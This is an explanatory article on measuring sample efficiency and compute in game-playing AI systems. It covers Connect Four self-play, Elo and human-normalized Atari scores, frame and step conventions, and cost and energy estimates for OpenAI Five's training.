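# Sample efficiency and compute cost in game-playing AI: how they are measured, and how to compare systems built on very different budgets

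## How game-playing systems learn, and what they use up

A game-playing AI system is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or an Atari video game. Early systems followed rules and scoring formulas that people wrote by hand, while most of the strong systems of the past ten years learned their own by playing. Researchers like games because the rules are exact, every game ends in a result, and a computer can play millions of games in a few hours. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) counts among the turning points the chess program Deep Blue's win over world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a 2013 program that learned Atari games from screen pixels, and the 4–1 win by DeepMind's AlphaGo over Go professional Lee Sedol in March 2016.

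A match result shows how strong a program is, but not how much it played beforehand or how many machines it used. Systems with similar results can differ greatly in both, which makes them awkward to compare. Teams also count different things under the same name, so a reader has to check what a published number covers. A method that wins on a huge budget may not win on a small one, and few people can repeat an experiment that filled a data center. A comparison that fairly shows which method learns fastest may be useless to someone choosing a program to run on a laptop.

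### The learning loop

Connect Four is a good example because it is small. Two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. A disc falls to the lowest free cell of its column, and the first player to line up four discs in any direction wins. The game has about 4.5 trillion possible positions, too many for anyone to memorize. A solver program can work out perfect play from any of them, so researchers can count a learner's mistakes as well as its wins.

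The part that learns is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. It takes the board as input and usually outputs a value, which estimates who will win from that position, and often also a policy, which gives each playable column a probability. Before training, the adjustable numbers are random, so the system's play is random too.

The program then learns in a loop. It receives the current board and picks a column, and the game carries out the move. When the game ends, the program gets a score: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. An update shifts the network's numbers slightly so that its estimates for the positions in that game move closer to the final result, and the next game starts. This kind of trial and error is called reinforcement learning, and each decision that the game carries out is an environment step. In the training runs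 of *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022), Connect Four games lasted about 25 moves on average, so a million games take about 25 million steps. Atari games fit the same loop, but the program receives screen images, chooses joystick movements, and earns points during the game.

The loop needs so many steps because the score comes late and doesn't show which moves led to it. A win after 25 moves gives credit to the blunders along with the good moves, and it takes a large number of games to tell them apart. The system also has to try moves that currently look worse, or it would never learn that some of them are better.

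### Self-play and search

A game-playing system needs an opponent to learn from, and the easiest opponent to provide is the system itself. In self-play, the system learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses the simplest form of self-play for an online strategy game, in which the current network controls both sides and every game supplies training data from both. The opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, and nobody has to collect human games.

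Many systems also look ahead before they move. Plaat describes the classic design, which dates from the early 1950s, as a search function that simulates the look-ahead people do in their heads and an evaluation function that scores how good each position is. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, uses a neural network for the evaluation and Monte Carlo tree search for the look-ahead. The search consists of many small simulations, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) divides each one into selection, expansion and backpropagation.

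In Connect Four, each simulation in the search has three steps. Selection starts from the current board and follows the continuations examined so far, choosing at each turn a move that has either done well or had few visits. When the path reaches a board the search has not yet examined, expansion uses the network to estimate the board's value and assign probabilities to the moves that follow. Backpropagation carries that value back along the path, flipping its sign at every turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. After a few hundred simulations, the program plays the column with the most visits or picks one at random in proportion to the visits.

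Suppose the network gives the center column a high probability. Most of the early simulations go there, and some of them reach a reply that gives the opponent three in a row with both ends open. The estimate for the center drops, and later simulations shift to another column. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives a chess version, in which a move wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply.

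During training, the search's visit counts also become the target for the policy, so the network learns to predict without searching what took hundreds of simulations to find. The next search then starts from these better predictions. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls this amplification, and it can take a network from random play to stronger than the best humans without any human games.

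### Three things a system uses up

Game-playing systems use three separate resources. Experience is the play itself, measured in steps or games. Training compute is the computation used to produce the finished player, including the computation for the games it learned from. In self-play with search, nearly all of the training compute goes into generating those games. Neumann and Gros, for example, ran their network forward roughly 2,000 times for every backward pass, the calculation used to adjust its parameters. Play-time compute is the computation the finished player uses to choose each move, so it keeps adding up for as long as anyone uses the program.

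*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compares two kinds of Connect Four learner that collected the same number of positions, about 150 million by the listed settings, and made the same number of updates. One follows the AlphaZero recipe, with up to 512 simulations a move. The other uses approximate value iteration (AVI), a much older and simpler method. It looks one move ahead, evaluates the board after each legal move, plays the move with the best value and stores that value as the network's next target. In three moves out of ten, it plays at random instead to keep exploring.

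| | AVI, no search | AlphaZero, 512 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | about 150 million positions | about 150 million positions |
| Training time | about 2 hours | about 2 days |
| Network evaluations per move when playing | at most 7 | 512 |

In matches between the trained players, scored from −1 (AVI always loses) to +1 (AVI always wins), AVI averaged −0.09. It was slightly weaker but used about a twenty-fourth of the training time and a seventieth of the work per move. The training times are only roughly comparable because the runs used different machines, most often with one GTX 1080 Ti, a 2017 graphics processor. Results also varied by game. AVI clearly beat AlphaZero, with a score of +0.38, on a small board of Hex, a game about connecting two sides. On Othello and 9×9 Go, a player that looked one move ahead lost to an opponent that ran 200 simulations per move.

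Sample efficiency is how well a system plays after a given amount of experience, or how little experience it needs to reach a given level. The two Connect Four learners are nearly equal on this measure, even though one took two days and the other two hours. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that sample efficiency in effect counts the resources used to run the game and leaves out those used by the learning algorithm. That is the right measure for a robot that breaks when it falls over, but a simulated move in Connect Four takes almost no compute, so sample efficiency there leaves out nearly all the resources used.

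One resource can also substitute for another. Jones found that on a 9×9 Hex board, a player trained with ten times as much compute can use about one-fifteenth of the compute during play and remain equally strong. Neumann and Gros found that larger networks play better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions, though they require more arithmetic per position. A low figure for one resource may therefore only mean that the team used a lot of another.

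The amount of play used per game in Atari research varies by a factor of more than 200,000. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, found that the most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion about five years later. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is an increase from 39 days of non-stop play to 47.6 years. At the low end, the Atari 100k benchmark allows about two hours of play per game.

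The 2015 system, DQN, took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours, because it ran on tens of Google's specialized AI chips. MuZero processed a hundred times as many frames in about a twentieth of the time, so neither frame count nor training time can substitute for the other as a measure.

### Putting a number on playing strength

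Efficiency compares what went in with how well the system plays, so the second half needs a scale. For games between two players the usual one is Elo, which comes from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. A player with a lead of D points should average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games. The formula also runs backwards. AVI's −0.09 against AlphaZero means that it took 45.5% of the points, which corresponds to a deficit of about 31 Elo.

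Braun's chess network shows how much of a rating can come from search. Its rating was 1,658 when it played its policy's moves directly and 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move. Taken literally, that gap of almost 1,600 points means the weaker version would score roughly one point in 10,000 games against the stronger one. The ratings come from games against the chess program Stockfish 13 at various fixed strengths, not from games between the two versions.

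Elo has two weaknesses for comparing systems. First, it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a case where this fails and the ratings carry no information. Second, its zero point is arbitrary, because adding 500 to every rating changes no prediction. Jones set perfect play at zero, while Braun's ratings rest on a published calibration of Stockfish. Elo ratings from different pools of opponents do not belong in the same ranking.

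Single-player video games have no opponent to rate against, and their scores run on wildly different scales. Researchers therefore convert them to a human-normalized score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the version used for DQN, with random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%:

100 × (score − random) / (human − random)

A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the final score, an agent's points minus its opponent's, lies between −21 and +21. Random play averages −20.7 and the human reference is 14.6. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained several published agents on the Atari 100k budget, including DIAMOND, which averaged 19.7. Its human-normalized score is therefore (19.7 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 1.14, or 114%. DreamerV3's score of −5.5 gives 43%.

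An Atari score expressed as a percentage of human performance depends heavily on who the human was. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reference as a person with two hours of play, so "superhuman" can mean only better than a near-beginner. The agent LBC averages 11,236%, while human world records average about 123,000%. Perfect play in Pong scores only 118%, but other games allow thousands of percent, so games with a low human reference and no maximum score have more influence on an average over many games.

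The reference tables also differ a little. For Breakout, Lu and colleagues use scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human, while *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists 1.6 and 27.9. A Breakout score of 30 is therefore 98% of human level by the first table and 108% by the second.

### Two ways to state efficiency

Given a scale for strength, we can compare the efficiency of two systems in two ways. We can fix the budget and report the score, for example that an agent reaches 114% on Pong after two hours of play, or we can fix the score and report the budget. Dorner uses the second method and defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples (frames, on Atari) that an algorithm needs to reach a chosen score on a chosen task.

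Dorner compares systems by how many frames they need to reach a set score, because ratios of frames are easier to interpret than ratios of scores. A system that gets the same result with half as many frames is twice as sample-efficient in any game. Doubling the score might be a trivial gain in one game and a huge one in another, and it is unclear whether it ever means playing twice as well. The drawback is that someone has to choose the target score. Dorner's estimates of how long Atari sample efficiency takes to double ranged from 10 to 18 months, depending on which older system's score he used as the target. The method also can't measure the sample efficiency of an algorithm that never reaches the target.

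A rating lead at equal compute can sometimes be converted into a compute saving at equal rating. In Jones's Hex experiments, the best players gained about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a method that is 150 points ahead at equal compute needs about half the compute to reach an equal rating, because 10^(150/500) is about 2. The conversion breaks down near perfect play, where two methods can tie on a large budget even though one of them reached that level with a tenth of the compute.

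On Atari, a system can finish training with a strong score without being more sample-efficient than its rivals. Dorner's example is LASER, which was strong after 200 million frames. Its score rose in an unusually straight line during training, so it reached the scores of older systems no sooner than its rivals did.

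## What counts as experience: frames, steps, games and imagined moves

Comparisons like Dorner's depend on a count of experience, which researchers measure in several units. The "100k" in one paper and the "200 million" in another may be in different units, which can make a comparison wrong by a factor of four. It is also unclear whether to count moves that a system only replayed from memory or imagined.

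### Units, and how to convert them

A frame is one picture on the game's screen. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, but few programs choose a new joystick action for each one. With frame skipping, the program picks an action and the emulator (software that imitates the console) repeats it for several frames, usually four. An environment step is one such decision, so it usually lasts about a fifteenth of a second. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) gives the same step length for its benchmark on Sonic games.

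A game, which many papers call an episode, runs from the start to the final result. A training position is one the system stores for its network to learn from, and each use of it in an update is a training presentation. A 25-move game of Connect Four gives 25 steps and 25 training positions. If the system uses each position four times, the game also gives 100 presentations. These counts can differ greatly within one run. Braun's chess system used 3.25 million games, 836.6 million presentations and about 100 billion search simulations.

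Atari research mostly uses two budgets. The smaller one, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 steps of four frames each, or 400,000 frames. That is about 1.9 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The older standard is 200 million frames.

| | Atari 100k | Older standard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 100,000 | 50 million | 500 |
| Frames | 400,000 | 200 million | 500 |
| Play at normal speed | 1.9 hours | 39 days | 500 |

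*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) correctly converts between frames and steps when it reports that its agent, EfficientZero, used 500 times less data than DQN. Dividing DQN's 200 million frames by EfficientZero's 100,000 steps gives 2,000 because the units don't match.

The mistake is easy to make because papers use these terms inconsistently. *Go-Explore* (2019) separates "game frames", which the emulator produces, from "training frames", which the agent acts on, and warns that it can sometimes be difficult to know which a reported number refers to. *NASDAQ* (2026) uses "time steps" for both, describing its budget as 100k time steps and also as 400k time steps in the original environment. Even Dorner's paper converts 200 million frames into 38.6 hours of play, when it should be 38.6 days.

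Researchers still use both budgets. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trains for 200 million frames per game, while much of the work on sample efficiency stops at 100,000 steps. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) shows that an algorithm's rank on one budget does not necessarily carry over to the other.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommends counting frames, including skipped ones, because the designer of an agent chooses how often it acts. An agent that repeats every action for eight frames would get 3.7 hours of play out of 100,000 steps, twice as much as one that repeats every action for four. A budget in frames removes that advantage.

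Counting experience in games can exaggerate the differences between agents. The first Atari benchmarks trained every agent for a fixed number of games, but in many Atari games a better player survives longer. If a beginner lasts one minute and a good player lasts ten, an agent that learns quickly could get several times as much practice in 1,000 games as one that learns slowly. Its lead would then look larger than it would if both had practiced for the same amount of time.

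Hours of human play are useful for comparing machines with people. Ye and colleagues estimated that a professional plays about five games a day, so the 21 million games AlphaZero played in training would take a person about 11,500 years.

### One real game, replayed a million times

Suppose Ana and Ben each learn Connect Four by playing one game against a stranger. Ana then forgets about it, while Ben goes over his game a million times in his head and easily beats Ana the next day. Both have played one real game, so by the usual count Ben is the more sample-efficient learner. That comparison is fair if the stranger's time was scarce, but misleading if we want to know how much work it took Ben to get good.

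Suppose Ben plays a stranger at a board game and later goes over the game in his head. If he only recalls the moves, he can work out where he went wrong, but he never sees a reply that the stranger didn't make. If he invents new continuations from a vague idea of how the game works, some of them will be wrong. If he knows the rules perfectly, he can play a million new games against himself. AlphaZero learns this way, and researchers count all of its self-play games as experience. Ben's imagined games would count as a million games of experience if we treat the board in his head as part of the game, but as none if we treat it as part of Ben.

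Reusing old moves is standard practice in Atari research. Agents in the DQN family keep their past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. The replay ratio is the number of learning updates per new environment step. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, and draws 32 stored steps for each update, so it uses each step about eight times on average. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) raised the ratio to 1 for Rainbow, a stronger successor of DQN, so that the agent used each step about 32 times.

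Replay has limits, because a network trained too many times on a small amount of early experience overfits to it. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* addressed this by resetting some or all of the network's parameters during training, which let it learn from an order of magnitude more updates than usual. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, combined such resets with a larger network and a replay ratio of 8 to create an agent called BBF.

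Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, increased compute while keeping the number of steps fixed. They trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates, which makes the learning targets less noisy. With the same 100,000 steps per game, the human-normalized score (averaged over the middle half of all runs) rose from 0.84 to 0.96, while compute rose by a factor of 8.11. Judged by steps alone, the five-network agent is the better learner. More compute doesn't guarantee a higher score, though. A single BBF network enlarged to about the same total size took 14 times the GPU-hours of the original and scored only 0.72.

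### Learned models and real rules

Some agents learn a model of the game and practice inside it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced the 100k budget with one such agent, SimPLe. It plays the real game for 6,400 steps. A network then learns to predict the next screen and the points scored from the last four screens and the chosen action. The agent practices against these predictions, returns to the real game for another 6,400 steps, and so on for 15 rounds.

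The whole run uses 102,400 real steps and 15.2 million imagined ones. At a fifteenth of a second per step, that is 114 minutes of real play and nearly 12 days of imagined play. Prediction errors build up as the agent moves further from what it has seen in the real game, so Kaiser and colleagues usually ended each imagined stretch after 50 steps and started the next from a recorded moment of real play.

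Leaving imagined steps out of a count of experience is reasonable, because they add no facts about the game beyond those in the real steps. But they take computation, and agents with the same number of real steps vary a lot in how much computation they use. The retuned Rainbow replayed 3.2 million stored steps, about a fifth of SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones, and drawing a step from memory is also faster than generating one with a network. Kaiser and colleagues later reported that each approach was ahead in 13 of the 26 games.

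Search also raises the question of what counts as experience. EfficientZero looks ahead before every move, but it does so inside a model that it learned from its 100,000 steps, so those steps are its only experience of the game. A chess program of the AlphaZero type looks ahead using the exact rules, so each simulation queries a perfect simulator for the position that follows a given move. Counts of games or moves played don't include these queries.

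This omission does little harm in chess, because a query reveals nothing that a player couldn't work out from the rules. It would matter much more in Atari. An agent that could save the emulator's state, try an action, look at the result and rewind would learn about the game from every attempt, but a count of the moves it finally played would leave those attempts out. A fair count for that agent has to include every frame the emulator produced. The same rule would add Braun's 100 billion simulations to his total, which shows why step counts for board games and for Atari don't belong in one ranking.

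### Demonstrations and prior knowledge

A system can also learn from games that somebody else played. In the extreme case, offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recordings and takes no steps of its own, so its step count is zero however large the set is. The simplest remedy is to count the demonstrations separately, as the title of a 2024 robotics paper, *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency*, suggests. Dorner notes that recordings can be cheap when people have to carry out the task anyway. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that a system trained only on recordings may do badly in situations they don't cover.

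Prior knowledge is harder to measure. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people learn Atari games quickly partly because they already know that planes fly, balls roll and bullets destroy aliens. The tester who set the human scores practiced each game for about as long as Atari 100k allows, but had a lifetime of such knowledge, while the agent's network started with random weights.

Machines can also learn before their steps are counted. Dorner found that SLAC, an agent for simulated robots, took 10,000 steps to prepare its network before the main training, and he could not be sure that the learning curves in early versions of the paper included them. Adding these steps made little difference, changing his estimates of the rate of progress by at most 0.3 months. The problem grows with the amount of preparation, and a network already trained on other games or on video can start well ahead at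 step zero.

### When real steps are scarce and when they are free

Whether any of this matters in practice depends on how hard real steps are to collect. Robots are slow and break easily, and live human opponents are scarce. A system that learned only from games against one professional, at five games a day, would get 1,825 games a year. In either setting it would make sense to use a lot of computation on every real step, as Ben did with his one game.

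At the other extreme, a single Atari emulator can produce more than 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed, according to Dorner. It could deliver the Atari 100k budget in just over a minute and 200 million frames in about nine hours, not counting the time the agent needs to choose actions and learn. For DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments, he cites a price of $25 for a billion frames.

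When steps take so little time to simulate, using fewer of them can make training slower. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning* provides two groups of settings for its simulated robots, one to save samples and one to save time. The time-saving settings collect more steps and make only one update for every two steps, because collecting new experience is faster than learning more from old experience. The most sample-efficient agent may therefore be a poor choice for someone with a fast simulator and limited time.

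### Dorner's measurement of progress

Dorner's 2021 study is the best-known attempt to measure how quickly sample efficiency improved. He took sample counts from the learning curves in published papers, without rerunning any systems, and tracked the lowest count achieved by each publication date. He fitted an exponential curve to these records to estimate how long sample efficiency took to double. The data cover the median score on 57 Atari games and two kinds of simulated robot control, one where the program reads the simulation's state directly and one where it sees only images.

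| Task | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|
| Atari, reaching DQN's score | 11 months |
| Atari, reaching the score of Double DQN | 10 months |
| Atari, reaching the score of Dueling DQN | 15 months |
| Atari, reaching the score of C51 | 18 months |
| Control from the simulation's state | 5 to 24 months, 11 on average |
| Control from images | 4 to 9 months, 5 on average |

The other three Atari targets are the scores of DQN's successors. These estimates are now dated, and some were unreliable from the start. The record for reaching C51's score in the fewest samples changed only once in three years. Dorner estimated a doubling time of 18 months with his main method, 1.2 months when he fitted only the results that set a record, and 42.6 months when he counted the stagnation up to August 2020. The fastest trends can't last either. On one walking task, the fitted curve implied that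 a single sample would be enough within six and a half years.

The early systems were not built to save samples. Their designers wanted high final scores and could easily simulate more play. Dorner reports that later researchers improved Rainbow's sample efficiency on small budgets more than tenfold just by changing its settings, mainly by updating the network more often. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or about three years of progress at 11 months each. Some of the measured trend must therefore reflect a change in what researchers were trying to do. Dorner accepts that this could distort his results, but notes that a large effect would make his curves systematically understate how many samples the early systems used, and they don't.

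The study also counts only samples from the final training run, leaving out those used to develop the system. Even so, economists had few other estimates to use. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research productivity, uses Dorner's 11-month doubling time for reinforcement learning from 2015 to 2019, but warns that such figures are coarse averages.

More recent measurements compare particular agents instead of fitting a trend to the whole literature. EfficientZero reached a median of 109% of the human score on the 26 games of Atari 100k, where DQN had reached 96% with 500 times as many frames. The two papers are 81 months apart, and a factor of 500 is about nine doublings, so the implied doubling time for sample efficiency is about nine months. This is close to Dorner's estimate, but it comes from a different and easier set of games, which excludes those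 that demand advanced exploration or memory. Schwarzer and colleagues counted the steps agents needed to reach human level on the same 26 games. BBF needed a fifth as many steps as the best earlier agent of its type and at most a sixteenth as many as DQN or Rainbow.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) set a harder target of beating the human score on all 57 games. The first agent to do so, Agent57, needed 78 billion frames, or 41 years of play. The paper's agent, MEME, needed 390 million, or 75 days. The 200-fold improvement in the title depends on each agent's slowest game, because an agent meets the target only once it has beaten the human score on every game. For individual games, the reduction in frames ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing, with a median of 35-fold.

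Kapturowski and colleagues chose a fixed performance target because they think a tight budget steers researchers toward games where exploration is easy. In their view, two hours of play is probably too little for an agent to learn anything meaningful about the hardest games from scratch.

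## What counts as compute: operations, machine-hours, money and energy

Step counts leave out computation, which researchers measure in operations, machine-hours, dollars or kilowatt-hours. The same training run can look very different depending on the unit.

OpenAI Five is a good system to try these measures on because its developers published an unusually detailed account of its training. OpenAI built it to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives its training compute as 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days.

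### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most of a neural network's arithmetic is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, counts that pair as two FLOP, as chip makers do, but notes that some measuring software counts it as one, so two careful counts of the same run can differ by a factor of two.

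A petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The unit measures an amount of work, despite its name, so a faster machine can complete it in less than a day.

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP, petaflop/s-day | Arithmetic | Time spent waiting for data, and usually the running of the game |
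| Device-hour | Use of one processor of a named type for one hour | How fast that processor is and how busy it was |
| Wall-clock time | Time from the start of training to the end | How many machines ran |
| Money | Rent or purchase price of the hardware | The amount of work, since prices vary by month and customer |
| Energy | Electricity for the hardware, sometimes with cooling | What the hardware cost to buy |

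### Two ways to estimate the operations

The more exact method is to count the operations in one pass through the network and multiply by the number of passes:

training FLOP = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of training examples, including repeats

The factor of 3 covers the forward pass, which turns a game position into the network's output, and the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applies the method to an early DQN, whose three main layers need 1.23 million, 0.66 million and 0.66 million multiply-add pairs, or about 2.5 million in all. Training made 5 million updates on 32 stored steps each, so the total is 2.5 million × 2 × 3 × 5 million × 32 = 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP. This total covers only the learning, not the passes that chose the joystick moves or the work of the Atari emulator.

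If a paper doesn't describe the network well enough, one can start from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the speed listed on the manufacturer's datasheet, and utilization is the fraction of it that the chip reaches in practice. Chips fall short of peak speed because they wait for data from memory or other chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of what university labs can afford to train, calls an assumption of 100% utilization unrealistic and reports timings from real GPUs.

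Utilization is the least reliable number in the formula. OpenAI assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs. Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% on single GPUs, and its database guide, *Estimation*, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large distributed runs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, a large language model, on H100 GPUs. With little effort to optimize, utilization may be 10%.

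Counting operations and estimating compute from the hardware usually give similar results. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, OpenAI got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days with the first method and 0.0058 with the second. Epoch AI tried both on several models and found that the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

### Testing both methods on Rerun

After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a second Dota 2 player, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and settings. They calculated its compute as 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days from their own logs and a software count of the operations in each update. Outside estimates can be compared with this figure.

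The network has 159 million parameters. At about two FLOP per parameter, a forward pass takes 318 million FLOP, and learning from one example takes three times that, or 954 million. Each update covered 983,040 steps, with five heroes per step, and Berner and colleagues show versions of Rerun up to number 56,000, with 32 updates between versions. Multiplying 954 million FLOP by those four numbers gives 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 97 petaflop/s-days, about two-thirds of OpenAI's figure. Training may have continued past version 56,000, and the two-FLOP rule doesn't account for parts of a network that can use the same parameters several times in a pass.

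The hardware method starts from the 512 GPUs that Rerun used for learning over 55 days, or 28,160 GPU-days. (Berner and colleagues give its end date as both June 12 and July 12, 2019, but only July fits their statement that it took two months.) When a paper doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI suggests using the average peak speed of GPUs in that year's papers and, for networks other than language models, assuming 40% utilization. The 2018 average of 9.4 trillion operations a second gives an estimate of 106 petaflop/s-days. The 2019 average of 67.9 trillion gives 765, which is five times too high. Readers can learn little from a count of GPU-hours unless they know which chip was used.

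### OpenAI Five on today's hardware

OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days equal 6.65 × 10^22 FLOP. The H100, an Nvidia data-center chip, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, it does 1.43 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the run would take 46,700 H100-hours.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports prices from actual rental deals in mid-October 2026. At $2.74 an hour, the bill would be $128,000.

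Epoch AI's formula for electricity multiplies the H100's 700 watts by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which gives about 1.38 kilowatts per chip. At that power, the run would use 64 megawatt-hours (MWh). The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | H100-hours | Rent | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 46,700 | $128,000 | 64 MWh |
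| 50% utilization | 37,300 | $102,000 | 51 MWh |
| 30% utilization | 62,200 | $170,000 | 86 MWh |
| 10% utilization | 186,700 | $511,000 | 257 MWh |
| 32-bit numbers | 689,600 | $1.9 million | 949 MWh |
| Median advertised price, $3.53 | 46,700 | $165,000 | 64 MWh |
| Highest listed price, $12.29 | 46,700 | $574,000 | 64 MWh |

OpenAI's margin of 50 petaflop/s-days changes the results by only 6.5%. The number format matters far more, because an H100 is about 15 times slower with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's database counts 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally, so the figure of 6.65 × 10^22 FLOP doesn't show which row applies.

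Rental prices also vary widely. The highest price in the table comes from *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a survey by the cloud company Spheron in which H100s rent for between $2.20 and $12.29 an hour. The rental index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. At the earlier price, the same 46,700 hours would have cost about $309,000. Companies that own their chips have different costs. Google, for example, may pay less per hour for its own chips than its customers do, but it also paid to develop them, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*.

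Buying one H100 costs $25,000 to $35,000 without a server, according to Spheron. To finish 46,700 hours of work in 55 days, the time Rerun took, a team would need 36 of them and would pay $900,000 to $1.26 million. That is at least seven times the rent, but the team would still own the chips afterwards. Comparisons of chips by speed per dollar often use the purchase price. Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does this, using peak 32-bit speeds and leaving out electricity and cooling.

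Wall-clock time is harder to convert. In principle, 46,700 H100-hours is more than five years on one chip or two days on a thousand. OpenAI Five actually trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts. Splitting work across more machines also wastes some compute. In early training, Rerun's setup used eight times as much data per update as a smaller test setup and needed about 2.5 times fewer updates to reach the same skill. The larger setup was therefore about 2.5 times faster but used about 3.2 times as much compute.

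### The rest of the bill

The figure of 770 petaflop/s-days covers only the GPUs that updated the network. Berner and colleagues estimate that these accounted for roughly 30% of the cost of the training run. Another 30% went to GPUs that chose the moves in the self-play games, 30% to CPUs that ran Dota 2 itself, and 10% to everything else.

The GPUs that chose moves did much less arithmetic per dollar than the GPUs that trained the network. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* counts 64s² FLOP per step for a Dota 2 network whose main layer has s units. With OpenAI Five's 4,096 units, that is about 1.07 billion FLOP, or four forward passes. Choosing the move takes one, and learning from it takes the equivalent of three. Rerun used 512 GPUs for each job and learned from nearly every step only once, so the GPUs that chose moves did roughly a third as much arithmetic as the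 others. They worked in small batches because games in progress need their next move quickly.

The 2019 proportions would put the full bill for OpenAI Five at about $430,000 at current H100 prices, but they probably no longer hold, because GPUs have become much faster at neural networks and the game runs on CPUs. Rerun's updates took 676,000 GPU-hours in 2019 and would take about 9,100 on H100s, costing $25,000. Its games kept 51,200 CPUs busy for 55 days, or 67.6 million CPU-hours, which would cost $676,000 even at an assumed price of one cent per CPU-hour. Newer CPUs would cut that bill, but not by the factor of 74 by which H100s cut the GPU-hours. A modern repeat of Rerun might therefore spend most of its money on running the games, which the petaflop/s-day figure doesn't include.

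### One player or two budgets

Rerun trained with about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute and won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five's final version. OpenAI Five needed more compute because its developers kept changing the game version, the network and the training settings while it learned. Restarting after each change would have taken too long, so they transferred the trained network into the new setup, a procedure they called surgery. They did this more than twenty times.

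The compute needed to train a Dota 2 champion depends on whether a team already has the final code and settings. A team that has them could plan for the 150 petaflop/s-days that Rerun used, or about $25,000 of H100 time for the updates. A team that had to discover the settings would need at least 770 petaflop/s-days, which excludes the compute OpenAI used before it last restarted training from scratch. A later OpenAI analysis lists this fivefold drop as an example of algorithmic progress. Some of the drop does reflect better algorithms, but Rerun also benefited from a game and network that stayed fixed from the first day.

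### Estimates for other game systems

Public estimates of compute vary widely. By OpenAI's ratios, AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that learned without human games, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and AlphaZero reached the same strength a year later with an eighth of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

| System | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, early version | 0.000027 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
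| OpenAI Five Rerun | 150 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| AlphaZero, to AlphaGo Zero's level | about 210 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
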